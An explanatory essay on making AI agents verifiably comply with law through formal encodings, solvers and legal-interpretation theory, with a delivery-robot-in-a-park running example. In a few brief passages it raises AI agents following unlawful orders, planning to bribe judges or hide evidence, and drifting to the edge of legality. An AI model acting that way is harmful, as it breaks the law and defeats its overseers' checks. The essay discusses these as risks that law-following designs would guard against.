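# Verifiable legal compliance by AI and what symbolic encodings of law contribute to it

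## From a statute to a verified claim of compliance

An AI system complies verifiably with the law when someone other than the system can check that its actions are lawful. One way to allow this is to translate the relevant law into formal logic and have a program test each planned action against the translation before the system acts. Such a translation is an encoding, a version of a legal text in a formal language that a computer can execute or reason over. Lawyers and computer scientists have worked on encodings since the 1950s, at first to make drafting clearer and later to automate decisions about citizenship, tax and benefits. Encodings now have a new use in checking the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks through a computer with little supervision.

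In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would follow its principal's instructions but refuse illegal orders. The law itself would place duties on the agent. They worry most that AI agents working for the state without this constraint may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human officials do.

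O'Keefe and colleagues see no need to translate the law into code for this purpose. They point out that current language models already reason about statutes in ordinary language "with some reliability", and they regard the older picture of a few hard-coded legal rules as out of date. But if a model reads a statute and reports that its plan is lawful, a regulator who doubts the report has to redo the legal analysis for each action. Heydari and Leowald (2026) object in *Closing the Loop* that current legal AI has no satisfactory way to separate formally verified steps from guesses, which may be highly accurate. Checking before acting is even more valuable for government agents, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from later suits. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to operate lawfully,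 treats the level of assurance as a design choice between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees.

### The robot and the park

A byelaw reads "No vehicles in the park." The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this rule to illustrate the open texture of ordinary and legal terms, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to unforeseen cases. A knee-high delivery robot with six wheels and an electric motor has to bring a parcel to a house on the far side of the park. Its planning software offers one route across the park and another along the streets around it.

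Three statements are enough to write the rule as logic:

- V: the robot is a vehicle.
- P: the route enters the park.
- B: taking the route breaks the byelaw.

The rule then becomes (V ∧ P) → B, or "if V and P, then B". For the route across the park, the facts are that V and P are both true.

A program called a solver draws the conclusion by deciding whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. A SAT solver handles statements that are either true or false. An SMT solver, such as Z3, also handles numbers, so a speed limit or a deadline can go straight into the formulas. To test whether a conclusion follows, a user gives the solver the rule, the facts and the opposite of the conclusion, which here are (V ∧ P) → B, V, P, and not-B. None of the eight combinations of true and false for V, P and B satisfies all four formulas, because the first three require B to be true and the last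 requires it to be false. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so B follows and the robot must not cross the park.

Proving that the street route complies is harder, although the byelaw obviously allows it. V is true and P is false, and the robot needs a proof of not-B. The solver receives the rule, the facts and B, and this time it can satisfy them all with V true, P false and B true, so not-B is unproved. The formula covers only what happens when a vehicle enters the park, and leaves open whether something else might also break the byelaw. To get the proof, whoever writes the encoding has to strengthen the rule to B ↔ (V ∧ P), "the route breaks the byelaw if, and only if, the robot is a vehicle and the route enters the park". That is a sensible reading, but the "only if" is the encoder's addition and does not appear in the five words of the byelaw. The proof also covers only this byelaw,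 and a different law may well keep robots off the pavement.

A person also supplied V. If V is missing from the facts, the solver can prove neither B nor not-B for the route across the park. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) labels this outcome "neutral". If someone sets V to false, reasoning that a parcel robot is more like a shopping trolley than a car, the solver gives an equally rigorous proof that the robot may cross. V is an input predicate, a condition that the encoding does not define further and that someone must judge true or false for each case. One could instead define V, say as anything with wheels and a motor, and the solver would then work it out from the robot's technical description. But a definition applies to every case, including those its writer never thought of, and this one would ban powered wheelchairs and admit a horse and cart.

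### Five steps

Every verified claim of compliance passes through the steps that the robot's route has just passed through.

| Step | In the park | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the text | Decide that "vehicle" covers delivery robots | A court would read the word differently |
| Encode it | Write B ↔ (V ∧ P) | The formula departs from the chosen reading, for instance by omitting an exception for ambulances |
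| Describe the facts | Record whether the route enters the park | The map is out of date |
| Derive the verdict | Run the solver | The solver has a bug, or runs out of time without an answer |
| Carry out the action that was checked | Drive the street route | The robot meets roadworks and cuts through the park |

A faithful encoding gives the same answer as the law, correctly interpreted, in every case it covers. Both of the first two steps must be correct, because a perfect formula for a mistaken reading is still unfaithful. The solver's guarantee applies only to the derivation.

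Some systems use a proof assistant instead of a solver for the derivation. A solver searches for the answer itself, and its users have to trust a large and complicated program. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or another program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the ones before it. The proof that crossing the park breaks the byelaw has two steps: from V and P, infer V ∧ P; from V ∧ P and the rule, infer B. Much longer proofs are checked in the same way. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author of the proof. This suits language models, because a model can produce ninety-nine bad proofs and one good one, and the kernel will accept only the good one. Heydari and Leowald want to carry this arrangement over from mathematics to law, on the principle that generation can be probabilistic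 as long as verification is deterministic.

Autoformalization is the translation of natural language into a formal language by a machine, today usually a language model. Given the byelaw, a model might return B ↔ (V ∧ P) with a note on what the letters mean. No kernel can certify that translation, because a kernel only checks whether one formula follows from others, and whether the formula matches the byelaw is a question about English and about law. The specification gap is the difference between what a formal statement means and what the law requires.

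### From 1957 to language models

The idea is older than any of this software. In *Symbolic Logic*, Layman Allen (1957) proposed that lawyers draft with a handful of explicit logical connectives, in a layout halfway between prose and notation, partly to close the gap between "if" and "only if" that troubles the robot on the street route. For example, a section of the American Uniform Sales Act let a seller cancel a contract when the goods were undelivered, the buyer had defaulted in one of several ways, and the seller gave notice. Each of the three conditions could be read as "if" or "if and only if", so the provision had 2³ = 8 possible readings. Allen also rewrote a tax rule on prizes and found that his version agreed with the statute in all 32 combinations of the relevant facts, though he had worked out the statute's answers from his own reading of it. He did not expect logic to settle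 everything, because courts have to fill gaps partly where statutes need general words and partly where drafters are careless. He offered his method as a remedy for careless drafting.

Nearly thirty years later, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated a large part of a statute into logic that a computer could run (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). They used Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of facts and rules of the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. By December, a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory was running about 150 of the roughly 500 rules. When asked whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen in January 1984, the program asked the user about Peter and his father, answered yes, and on request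 displayed the rules it had applied. For vague conditions such as "good character", the group chose the simplest approach, which was to assume that the condition held and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

Language models revived the idea because they can draft an encoding directly from the statutory text. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) sets out the usual approach, in which the model turns clauses into formal constraints and a solver tests whether they can all be satisfied on the facts of a case. If they cannot, the result also identifies the conflicting provisions.

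The new systems differ in which of the five steps they emphasize. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which converts traffic rules into Prolog, focuses on interpretation, requiring the model to identify the elements of a rule and describe the scene in plain language before it writes any logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), a system for financial law, does much of the encoding in advance and retrieves the solver code that fits each query from a database. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) concentrates on the facts of criminal cases. One agent reads the case as a prosecutor would and another as defence counsel would, and each extracts its own list of facts for the solver. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) is the closest to the park robot. It encodes the junction rules of the British Highway Code and focuses on the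 last step, the action itself. In its simulation, monitoring agents watch the vehicles as they drive and record possible violations.

### Removed or relocated

All of these systems raise the question of whether the formal step removes interpretive error or moves it to the second step, the encoding.

Heydari and Leowald, who are among the optimists, argue that a meaningful portion of the law, such as deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules, leaves no room for competing interpretations, and that a formal check there gives provable correctness. For the rest of the law, they claim only that the check shows that an argument covers every required step and that the links between the steps are valid, while people may still dispute the premises. Even in the favourable cases, the system certifies only that the result follows from the formalized rules. Their design also checks the encoding,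 for example by testing that every input produces a defined output and that no two rules conflict. These checks catch malformed encodings, but they would pass a version of the park byelaw that lets the robot in because it defines a vehicle as anything that carries passengers.

Sergot and colleagues ran into this problem when they encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. Under the obvious encoding, a program with no information about the parents therefore concludes that neither qualifies and denies the foundling citizenship, which the act would grant. Every step of the derivation is correct, and the group noticed the mistake only because they already knew the right answer.

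Language models make such choices too, and a reviewer is less likely to learn why. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) compared encodings of European Union law by nine models and found the models evenly split over whether the AI Act prohibits a particular police use of biometric categorization. Legal commentators also disagree on this point.

Moving the error may still be an improvement if it ends up where somebody can see it. Wang and Gilpin took contract questions that legally trained annotators had answered and relabelled them under a strict definition, on which a conclusion follows only if the contract's text and the conclusion's negation cannot both be true. A substantial proportion of the conclusions no longer followed, mostly because they rested on background knowledge that the contract did not state. The system they propose would find the smallest set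 of extra assumptions that restores the conclusion and ask a lawyer to review them. In the park example, the only such assumption is that a delivery robot is a vehicle, which a lawyer can accept or reject in a minute. The "only if" hidden in the same encoding is much easier to miss. Sergot and colleagues, who repeatedly revised their early rules as they reached later sections of the act, compared an encoding to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A mathematician can derive theorems from axioms with complete rigour, they wrote, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

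## Rules, standards and open texture

Most of the trouble in encoding the park byelaw comes from the word "vehicle", which has what philosophers call open texture. Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945. His German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe* (the porosity of concepts), and William Kneale suggested the English term, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate P, such as "is a vehicle", as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor any fact about the world determines whether P applies.

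One of Waismann's examples is gold. Chemists of his time could identify gold by the lines in its spectrum, and in practice people had no doubt about what to call gold. But if someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation, chemists would have to decide whether to call it gold, because nobody had such a substance in mind when defining the word.

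Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because some men are borderline cases, and a rule-maker can remove the borderline by defining a tall man as one who is at least 1.835 metres tall. This does not work for open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the doubt will come from. The philosopher Simon Blackburn illustrates this with the word "mother". It caused little difficulty as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Medical technology separated the two, and now even a carefully drafted statute that uses only the word "mother" does not settle who the mother is in some families. Lawmakers can decide the new cases or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother", but the new terms will have gaps too.

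Some philosophers exempt scientific terms like "gold" from open texture because they think nature has fixed boundaries that science will eventually find. That would not help an encoder much, since few legal terms name natural kinds, and Shapiro and Roberts find open texture most plausible for artefacts such as cars and houses. Ben-Yami (2025), who traces the idea to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The truth of V, "the robot is a vehicle", may be unknown because the robot's technical file is missing, or unsettled because no court has ruled on robots. A solver proves neither B nor not-B in either case, but the difference matters in practice because searching for information can help only when the file is missing.

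### The war memorial and the sleeping passenger

H. L. A. Hart brought the problem into legal theory. He argued that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, which plainly includes cars, and a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, held that applying a rule in the penumbra "cannot be a matter of logical deduction". A decision that an aeroplane is not a vehicle can still be rational, but not because it follows logically from premises, and Hart thought it natural to look for its rationality in some idea of what the law ought to be. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the aeroplane example from a 1931 case in which the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under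 a statute on moving stolen vehicles across state lines.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller denied that a rule's words alone determine its core. This matters for encoding because Hart's picture seems to make it safe to encode the core and leave the penumbra to people. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked whether the byelaw would stop a group of patriots from putting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet it is far from obvious that the byelaw excludes it. Fuller argued that cars seem easy only because every plausible purpose of the byelaw excludes them. A noisy car has to stay outside whether the byelaw exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot.

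Fuller's other example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in any railway station. Police arrest a passenger who is waiting at three in the morning for a late train, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Encoded literally, the statute makes a person guilty if and only if the person is asleep and in a station. Given the facts, a solver would prove that the passenger is guilty and the man with the blanket is innocent. Fuller suggests that a judge might well decide both cases the other way without being unfaithful to the law. He offers a better reading of "sleep", on which the offence is to settle down for the night on a bench or the floor, whether or not one has dozed off. An encoder could formalise that reading, but Fuller arrived at it by thinking about the two men and about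 tramps on station benches, and nothing in the original formula indicates that another reading is needed.

Whether the delivery robot is allowed may depend on which of Fuller's two purposes the byelaw serves. A byelaw meant to preserve quiet might admit the robot because its motor is electric, while one meant to prevent injuries might not, because the robot is knee-high and moves among people. The weight a judge may give to such purposes also varies. Schauer reads the whole dispute as one about formality, to which legal systems can be committed to different degrees. The encoding that bans the memorial truck is therefore faithful in a system whose judges keep strictly to the words but wrong in one whose judges follow purpose.

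### Before or after the conduct

Lawmakers often leave the content of a law open on purpose. A rule, such as a 50 km/h speed limit, fixes what is required before people act, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves the content for someone to fix afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares them by cost. Rules are usually more expensive to create, because the lawmaker has to work out in advance what conduct to require. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to predict what will be required and a court has to work it out again for past conduct.

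Suppose a council could spend £20,000 studying safe speeds for delivery robots and then set a limit that costs an operator £1 to look up. Or it could require "a reasonable speed" at no drafting cost and leave each operator to spend £5 on advice. The rule saves £4 per use, so it becomes cheaper overall after 5,000 uses. Fixing the law's content in advance therefore tends to be cheaper for conduct that happens constantly. For rare and varied conduct, the lawmaker would be solving problems that may never arise. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

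Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is, which people often confuse. A limit of 10 km/h is a simple rule, and a limit that varies with the width of the path, the weather and the time of day is a complex one, but the content of both is set before the robot sets out. The simple limit is over- and underinclusive. It forbids a robot from going 12 km/h in an empty park at night and allows it to go 9 km/h through a group of toddlers.

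By this reasoning, rules suit an AI agent that performs the same kind of action thousands of times a day, and encoding them is extra work done once, in advance. But an encoder who turns "a reasonable speed" into "at most 10 km/h" goes beyond translation and makes a decision that the council left to the courts, early and without a court's authority. A judge could later find, without changing the standard, that 8 km/h was unreasonable on a crowded Sunday, even though the agent had a valid proof that it complied with the encoded limit.

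Many provisions combine rules and standards. The British Nationality Act, which Sergot and colleagues encoded, requires an applicant for naturalisation on the ordinary route to be of good character and to have spent at most 450 days outside the country in five years. A program can count the days, but the limit is itself subject to a standard, because the act lets the Home Secretary overlook excess absences if he "thinks fit" in the special circumstances of the case. A program that rejects every applicant with more than 450 days of absence therefore leaves out part of the law.

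In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a study of government projects that publish law as code, Diver argues that this openness is not a defect, because legal rules work only when someone interprets them in context as they are applied and people can contest that interpretation. Self-executing code can remove the opportunity to do either. This objection is strong against encodings that replace the legal text, but weaker against those that check an action and visibly leave the open questions to a person. Diver thinks that some of the projects he studies could improve legal protection.

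### Four obstacles

When people say that law is too unclear to encode, they may mean any of four difficulties, and logic copes with them very differently.

A legal term may be vague. If a byelaw forbids robots "near the playground", an encoder can write a distance into the formula, say 50 metres. An SMT solver will apply that distance exactly, but it is the encoder's choice. If the encoder doesn't choose a distance, the formula can only contain "near" as a condition for someone else to judge.

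Syntactic ambiguity is different because each reading can be stated completely in logic. A sign that reads "No bicycles or scooters with motors" bans an object either if (bicycle ∨ scooter) ∧ motor or if bicycle ∨ (scooter ∧ motor), depending on whether "with motors" applies to bicycles. A solver can search for an object that the two formulas treat differently, and it will find the ordinary pedal bicycle. The scope of an exception can be ambiguous in the same way. In "no cycling or skating except on Sundays", the exception may cover both activities or only skating. Layman Allen's count of eight readings in the sales act dealt with this kind of ambiguity, over "if" and "only if". Logic cannot settle which reading is the law, but it reduces the question to a short list of readings and identifies the cases in which the choice between them matters.

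Provisions may also conflict. Suppose a second byelaw gives licensed carriers the right to use every path in the town. For a licensed robot on a park path, the first byelaw makes the crossing unlawful and the second makes it lawful. A solver detects the conflict because the two rules and the facts cannot all be true together. It must check for this before trying to prove anything, because a contradictory set of rules and facts stays unsatisfiable whatever the solver adds to it, so every conclusion counts as proved. Without the check, the robot could obtain proofs both that it may cross and that it may not. If the law establishes which byelaw prevails, an encoder can write that priority into the logic; otherwise, lawyers must resolve the conflict.

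Unforeseen cases are the hardest because the solver may give a wrong answer with no sign of error. Suppose the encoding defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, and the company replaces its robot with a drone that crosses the park at head height. The drone has no wheels, so V is false and the solver produces a valid proof that the flight complies. Fuller's memorial truck leads to the opposite error. It has wheels and a motor, and the formula contains no condition about memorials, so the solver finds a violation. An unforeseen case reaches a person only if the encoding leaves a question open for someone to answer, and even then that person has to notice that the case is new.

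### What encoders do with open terms

In *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, Bench-Capon and Visser call open texture a pervasive problem and say that any system for cases that are not entirely straightforward has to deal with it. They report that people usually divide attempts to do so into rule-based, case-based and statistical approaches.

The simplest rule-based method is the input predicate, such as V in the park rule B ↔ (V ∧ P). Leaving V undefined makes the formula hard to dispute. But the robot's operator and the park keeper can agree on the formula and every step of the derivation and still reach opposite verdicts, because one enters V as false and the other as true. This is the same argument they would have had over a definition of "vehicle" in the encoding, except that it is now about how to describe the robot rather than about the rule. Hart warned that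 facts do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded", and that someone has to take responsibility for the label, with all its practical consequences.

The arrangement still has advantages. If the route stays outside the park, P is false and the solver proves not-B whatever the value of V, so nobody has to classify the robot. For a longer provision, a program can work out which open questions affect the result, ask a person only those, and record who answered them. With a definition, the author's judgement affects every later verdict but isn't visible in it. However, a person who has to classify thousands of cases may do it carelessly or inconsistently.

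Another method is to encode rival readings side by side. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon looks back on a 1988 paper he wrote with Marek Sergot, who worked on the British Nationality Act project. They proposed treating rival rules for an open-textured term as sources of arguments for and against a conclusion, which raised the question of what makes an argument persuasive. Suppose one reading counts anything with wheels and a motor as a vehicle, and another counts anything that carries people. A car is a vehicle on both readings and a suitcase on neither. The delivery robot is a vehicle only on the first, and a pushchair only on the second. A program that runs the solver separately on each reading can therefore identify the cases where the choice of reading matters. This doesn't settle what an agent should do in those cases, which depends on what compliance means when the law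 is unsettled.

Courts do choose between such readings. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the American mask mandate on public transport, partly because of how she read the word "sanitation". *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes how she considered two dictionary senses, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and chose the first, which does not cover masks. Other scholars analysed ordinary usage and reached the opposite result. An encoding with both senses would have shown the disagreement but given no reason to prefer either sense, and it would have omitted any third sense that nobody had listed.

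*Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* (1995) tries to build the choice between interpretations into the program. In its model, legal knowledge has to adapt to the circumstances of each case, and a higher layer of knowledge determines whether an adaptation is lawful. That layer is also indeterminate, so it needs another one above it, and so on. Each layer can make the reasons for a choice more explicit, but somebody still has to make the choice at the top layer.

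Case-based systems start from decisions instead of definitions. The AI researchers Donald Berman and Carole Hafner described a case by its factors, which, as Bench-Capon explains, are features that may be present or absent and that favour one side when present. The earlier program HYPO, by Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, used dimensions, which can also express degrees, so that speed could count for more as it rises. Suppose a court has held that a mobility scooter is not a vehicle under the byelaw. Its motor and passenger counted towards "vehicle" and its low speed counted against. A program can mechanically compare the delivery robot with the scooter. The robot also has a motor and is just as slow, but it carries nobody. The argument for excluding it is therefore weaker than the one that failed against the scooter, and consistency seems to require the park keeper to admit it.

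The park keeper's lawyer would answer that a scooter has a driver who can watch out for children. Nobody listed that feature in the earlier case because every scooter has a driver. Once it is added, the comparison no longer settles the question. Case-based models are good at reusing past court decisions and can help with vague terms. But they have much the same problem with unforeseen cases as definitions do, because their list of features was drawn up for other things.

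### How much of the law is clear

All these examples are hard cases, and they may make hard cases seem more common than they are. Hart directed the park example at the legal realists, American lawyers who stressed how little rules determine what judges do. Schauer explains that Hart thought many of them focused on hard appellate cases and so vastly underestimated how often the law gives a clear answer in everyday life. Clear cases, such as a lorry driving across the flower beds, rarely reach court, because people mostly go to court when both sides think they might win. The reported cases are therefore a skewed sample. Some realists knew this, including Karl Llewellyn, who wrote that litigated disputes bear the same relation to the mass of ordinary ones "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life".

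This is the best argument for encoding. An agent that files tax returns or books deliveries will mostly perform routine actions to which the law gives a plain answer, and a checked derivation is worth having for those actions. Because most of its actions are routine, a test made up of court cases would probably understate how often an encoding is right in ordinary use. Fuller's objection does not defeat this argument, since he agreed that cars are an easy case and disputed only the reason.

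Still, the law may be less determinate for AI agents than it is in ordinary human life. A delivery robot is itself one of Hart's new variants on the familiar, and much of the law that covers it has never been applied to such a robot. If an agent performs a million actions and the law is clear on 99 per cent of them, the other 10,000 are unclear. And an agent told to find the cheapest lawful option will be pushed towards the edge of what is lawful, where the unclear cases are.

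### Language models as readers

A language model seems to make these methods unnecessary, since it can answer the question about the robot directly. Nay (2023) built a research programme on this hope in *Law Informs Code*. He argued that nobody can write "if-then" rules for every situation an AI will meet, but that people already use legal standards to carry shared expectations over to new situations, and AI could learn these standards from the large body of material the legal system produces. This would also change Kaplow's comparison. If a model can quickly and reliably determine what a standard requires of a planned action, standards lose much of their extra cost to the people who have to follow them.

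Judges have begun to try something similar for ordinary meaning. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) notes two opinions in which the American judge Kevin Newsom discusses asking language models about key terms. The first, from 2024, concerned whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom thought models could become one tool among several, partly because they are trained on so much everyday writing.

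Pruss and Allen describe two ways of putting such a question to a model. One is to ask it what percentage of the public would call a given object a vehicle. The other is to measure how close the words "vehicle" and "bicycle" are in the numerical representations that models use for words. Both methods correlated significantly with the answers to a survey that asked 2,800 English speakers whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other objects were vehicles. This is evidence that models pick up ordinary usage, but it is weaker evidence about the robot, because a correlation over a whole list can come largely from objects like buses, on which nearly everyone agrees. And if 55 per cent of people would call the robot a vehicle, somebody still has to decide whether that makes V true.

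The evidence on stability is mixed. In the second of his opinions, on whether a robber had "physically restrained" a victim, Newsom asked three models ten times each what the phrase meant. The answers varied in wording and length, but he found that they shared a common core. That is reassuring about definitions, but an agent must also apply them to facts, and the models that Vernie and Grabmair compared disagreed over police use of biometrics under the AI Act. If an agent's verdict depends on which model it runs, a regulator who repeats the check with another model may get a different answer, and neither answer comes with a proof that could settle the matter.

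Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, whom Pruss and Allen cite, object that too little is known about the training data to treat the models' answers as a sample of ordinary speech, and that later training on human feedback may distort those answers further. Pruss and Allen assume, for argument's sake, that a model could predict public opinion closely. They object instead that deciding what a legal term covers involves a value judgement, and that even an accurate prediction of what most people would say lacks the democratic authority to replace a court's judgement.

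## What counts as compliance when the law is unsettled

The operator of a delivery robot has to choose a route even if no court has decided whether the robot is a vehicle. An agent that checks its actions in advance often faces the same problem. It can comply with clear law by doing what the law requires. When the law is unsettled, someone must first define what the agent has to show about an action, because a solver or an auditor can only check a claim with a definite meaning.

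### Which laws bind an agent

Designers also have to choose which laws an AI agent should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want agents to obey literally every law, which they think could be overly burdensome. They care far more that an agent refrains from murder, or respects the Constitution when it works for the government, than that it never jaywalks. Kolt and colleagues raise the question of which jurisdiction's laws apply. A travel-booking agent may run on a server in Ireland for a user in Brazil, with a developer in California and a hotel in Japan. They suggest that an agent could follow the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally bind the agent.

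At present the duties fall on people and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", entities to which the law attributes actions and assigns duties without necessarily granting rights. They argue that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could do so and could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers making AI agents legal actors the most feasible part of the proposal. Spanish law already lets people sue certain investment funds in the funds' own name, although the funds are not legal persons. But O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a repeated concern that ruling fairly on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it some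 rights, such as the right to counsel or to appeal.

Many offences also depend on a state of mind, which O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring from outside evidence. One possible rule is that an agent "knows" any information it was given while running, and its instructions would be evidence of what it intended. Courts could also look at the reasoning a model writes out before answering, although this may not reflect how it reached the answer. These inferences are easier to make after the event, but O'Keefe and colleagues also propose a shortcut for checking in advance. One offence consists of knowingly or recklessly making a false statement to obtain property. An agent that never makes false statements for that purpose cannot commit it, whatever its state of mind, so the checker only has to determine whether the statement is false. The agent then follows a stricter rule than people do,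 because a person who makes an honest mistake does not commit the offence.

### One byelaw, three readings

Suppose lawyers find three defensible readings of "No vehicles in the park", and estimate the chance that a court would adopt each one:

- The motor reading covers anything with wheels and a motor (40 per cent).
- The passenger reading covers anything that carries people (35 per cent).
- The danger reading covers any machine that endangers people on foot, which the robot does at full speed but not at walking pace (25 per cent).

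Crossing the park saves the operator £5 at full speed and £3 at walking pace, compared with the street route. The fine for a breach is £10.

For any action *a*, let L(*a*) be the total probability of the readings on which *a* is lawful. A solver can identify those readings by testing the action against an encoding of each one. Crossing at full speed is lawful only on the passenger reading, so L = 0.35. Crossing at walking pace is lawful on the passenger and danger readings, so L = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The street route is lawful on all three, so L = 1. The table lists the most profitable action that each definition of compliance allows.

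| Definition of compliance | Action | What a third party has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best reading | Streets | The argument that the motor reading is the best |
| Act as a court would probably decide | Park, walking pace | The forecast of 60 per cent |
| Reach 20 per cent confidence | Park, full speed | The estimate of 35 per cent |
| Reach 40 per cent confidence | Park, walking pace | The estimate of 60 per cent |
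| Reach 75 per cent confidence | Streets | That no park crossing reaches 75 per cent |
| Act with reasonable care or in good faith | Depends on what the operator did to find out | Records of the enquiries and the reasons |
| Act only where every defensible reading permits it | Streets | The list of readings, and one solver run for each |

The best reading and the likely judgment point to different routes. The motor reading has more support than any other single reading, but the readings that allow a slow crossing have a combined probability of 60 per cent. If 20 judges split eight, seven and five between the readings, they would acquit the operator of a slow crossing by twelve votes to eight, even though the largest group would convict.

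Reasonable care and good faith depend on the operator's conduct as well as on the odds. An operator who asked the parks office and kept its reply may have acted reasonably in crossing, while one who guessed may not have, even though their robots did the same thing. Asking takes little effort, and an operator who plans thousands of crossings has little excuse for not asking. The workshop proceedings describe a proposal that measures care by results. Under it, an AI would behave unreasonably if it caused injury more often than humans and AIs as a whole do when engaged in the same kind of conduct. An inspector could check this from accident records, but only after accidents have happened, and the injury rate is weak evidence of whether a particular crossing was careful.

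The strictest definition is the easiest to check, because the solver only has to show that the action is lawful on each of the three readings. Two auditors who disagree about how likely each reading is will still get the same result if they agree on the list of readings. But a single eccentric reading, such as one on which the pavement along the fence counts as part of the park, would block the street route as well. To keep such readings out, somebody has to decide how plausible a reading must be to count as defensible, which again means setting a confidence level.

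### Best judgment or predicted judgment

O'Keefe and colleagues see problems with letting an agent act on its own best reading of the law. The agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. In some cases the law may also be indeterminate, with no best reading to find.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to predict what a court would do. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that a legal duty is nothing but a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or not doing something. Following such predictions ties the agent to a human source of authority. However, some rules that bind the executive branch of government are unlikely ever to come before a court, so the agent would have no decision to predict. This is awkward for the proposal, because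 O'Keefe and colleagues consider law-following agents most important in government.

An agent might also improve its forecast by improper means, such as planning to bribe a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues would forbid it to consider such possibilities. They compare its task to the "Erie guess" that American federal judges make when they must apply state law on a point that the state's courts have not settled. The judge estimates how the state's highest court would rule, but may not reason that the swing vote is easily bribed. With this restriction, prediction becomes much more like ordinary legal reasoning, and the two definitions differ mainly in cases like the slow crossing, where several readings lead to the same verdict.

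A forecast is also hard to audit, because one ruling cannot show whether 60 per cent was the right estimate. No court is likely to decide 100 cases about robots in parks, and even that many independent rulings would barely distinguish an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that tosses a coin. Over 100 rulings, chance alone moves the proportion of wins by about five percentage points.

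### How American tax law grades confidence

American tax practice has used confidence levels for decades. Taxpayers have to take positions on unsettled questions when they file returns, and the penalty for a wrong position depends partly on how well the law supported it. The levels come from the Internal Revenue Code and the Treasury regulations, mainly those under section 6662.

| Level | Test in the regulations | Usual gloss | Effect |
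|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Significantly higher than "not frivolous"; a merely arguable claim fails | About 20 per cent | Avoids the penalty for a substantial understatement of tax if the taxpayer discloses the position |
| Substantial authority | The weight of supporting authorities is substantial compared with that of opposing ones | About 40 per cent | Avoids the same penalty without disclosure |
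| More likely than not | The chance of success exceeds 50 per cent | Over 50 per cent | Forms part of the defence for certain tax shelters |

Only the 50 per cent figure is in the regulations. The other figures come from practitioners, who differ by several percentage points, especially on a reasonable basis. An older rule for paid tax preparers also included a number, about one chance in three.

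Suppose a taxpayer claims a deduction that saves her $10,000, and a court later rejects it. She owes the $10,000 plus interest, however confident she was. If the understatement counts as substantial, she also owes a 20 per cent penalty, or $2,000, unless she had substantial authority for the position, or had a reasonable basis for it and disclosed it. Her confidence level therefore affects only the penalty. Tax law separates whether she was right from whether she was entitled to act as she did, and a definition of compliance for AI agents could do the same. This works well in tax because a later payment can correct the mistake. It would work badly for a robot that might knock someone over, so the confidence level an agent must reach before acting should depend on whether the action can be undone.

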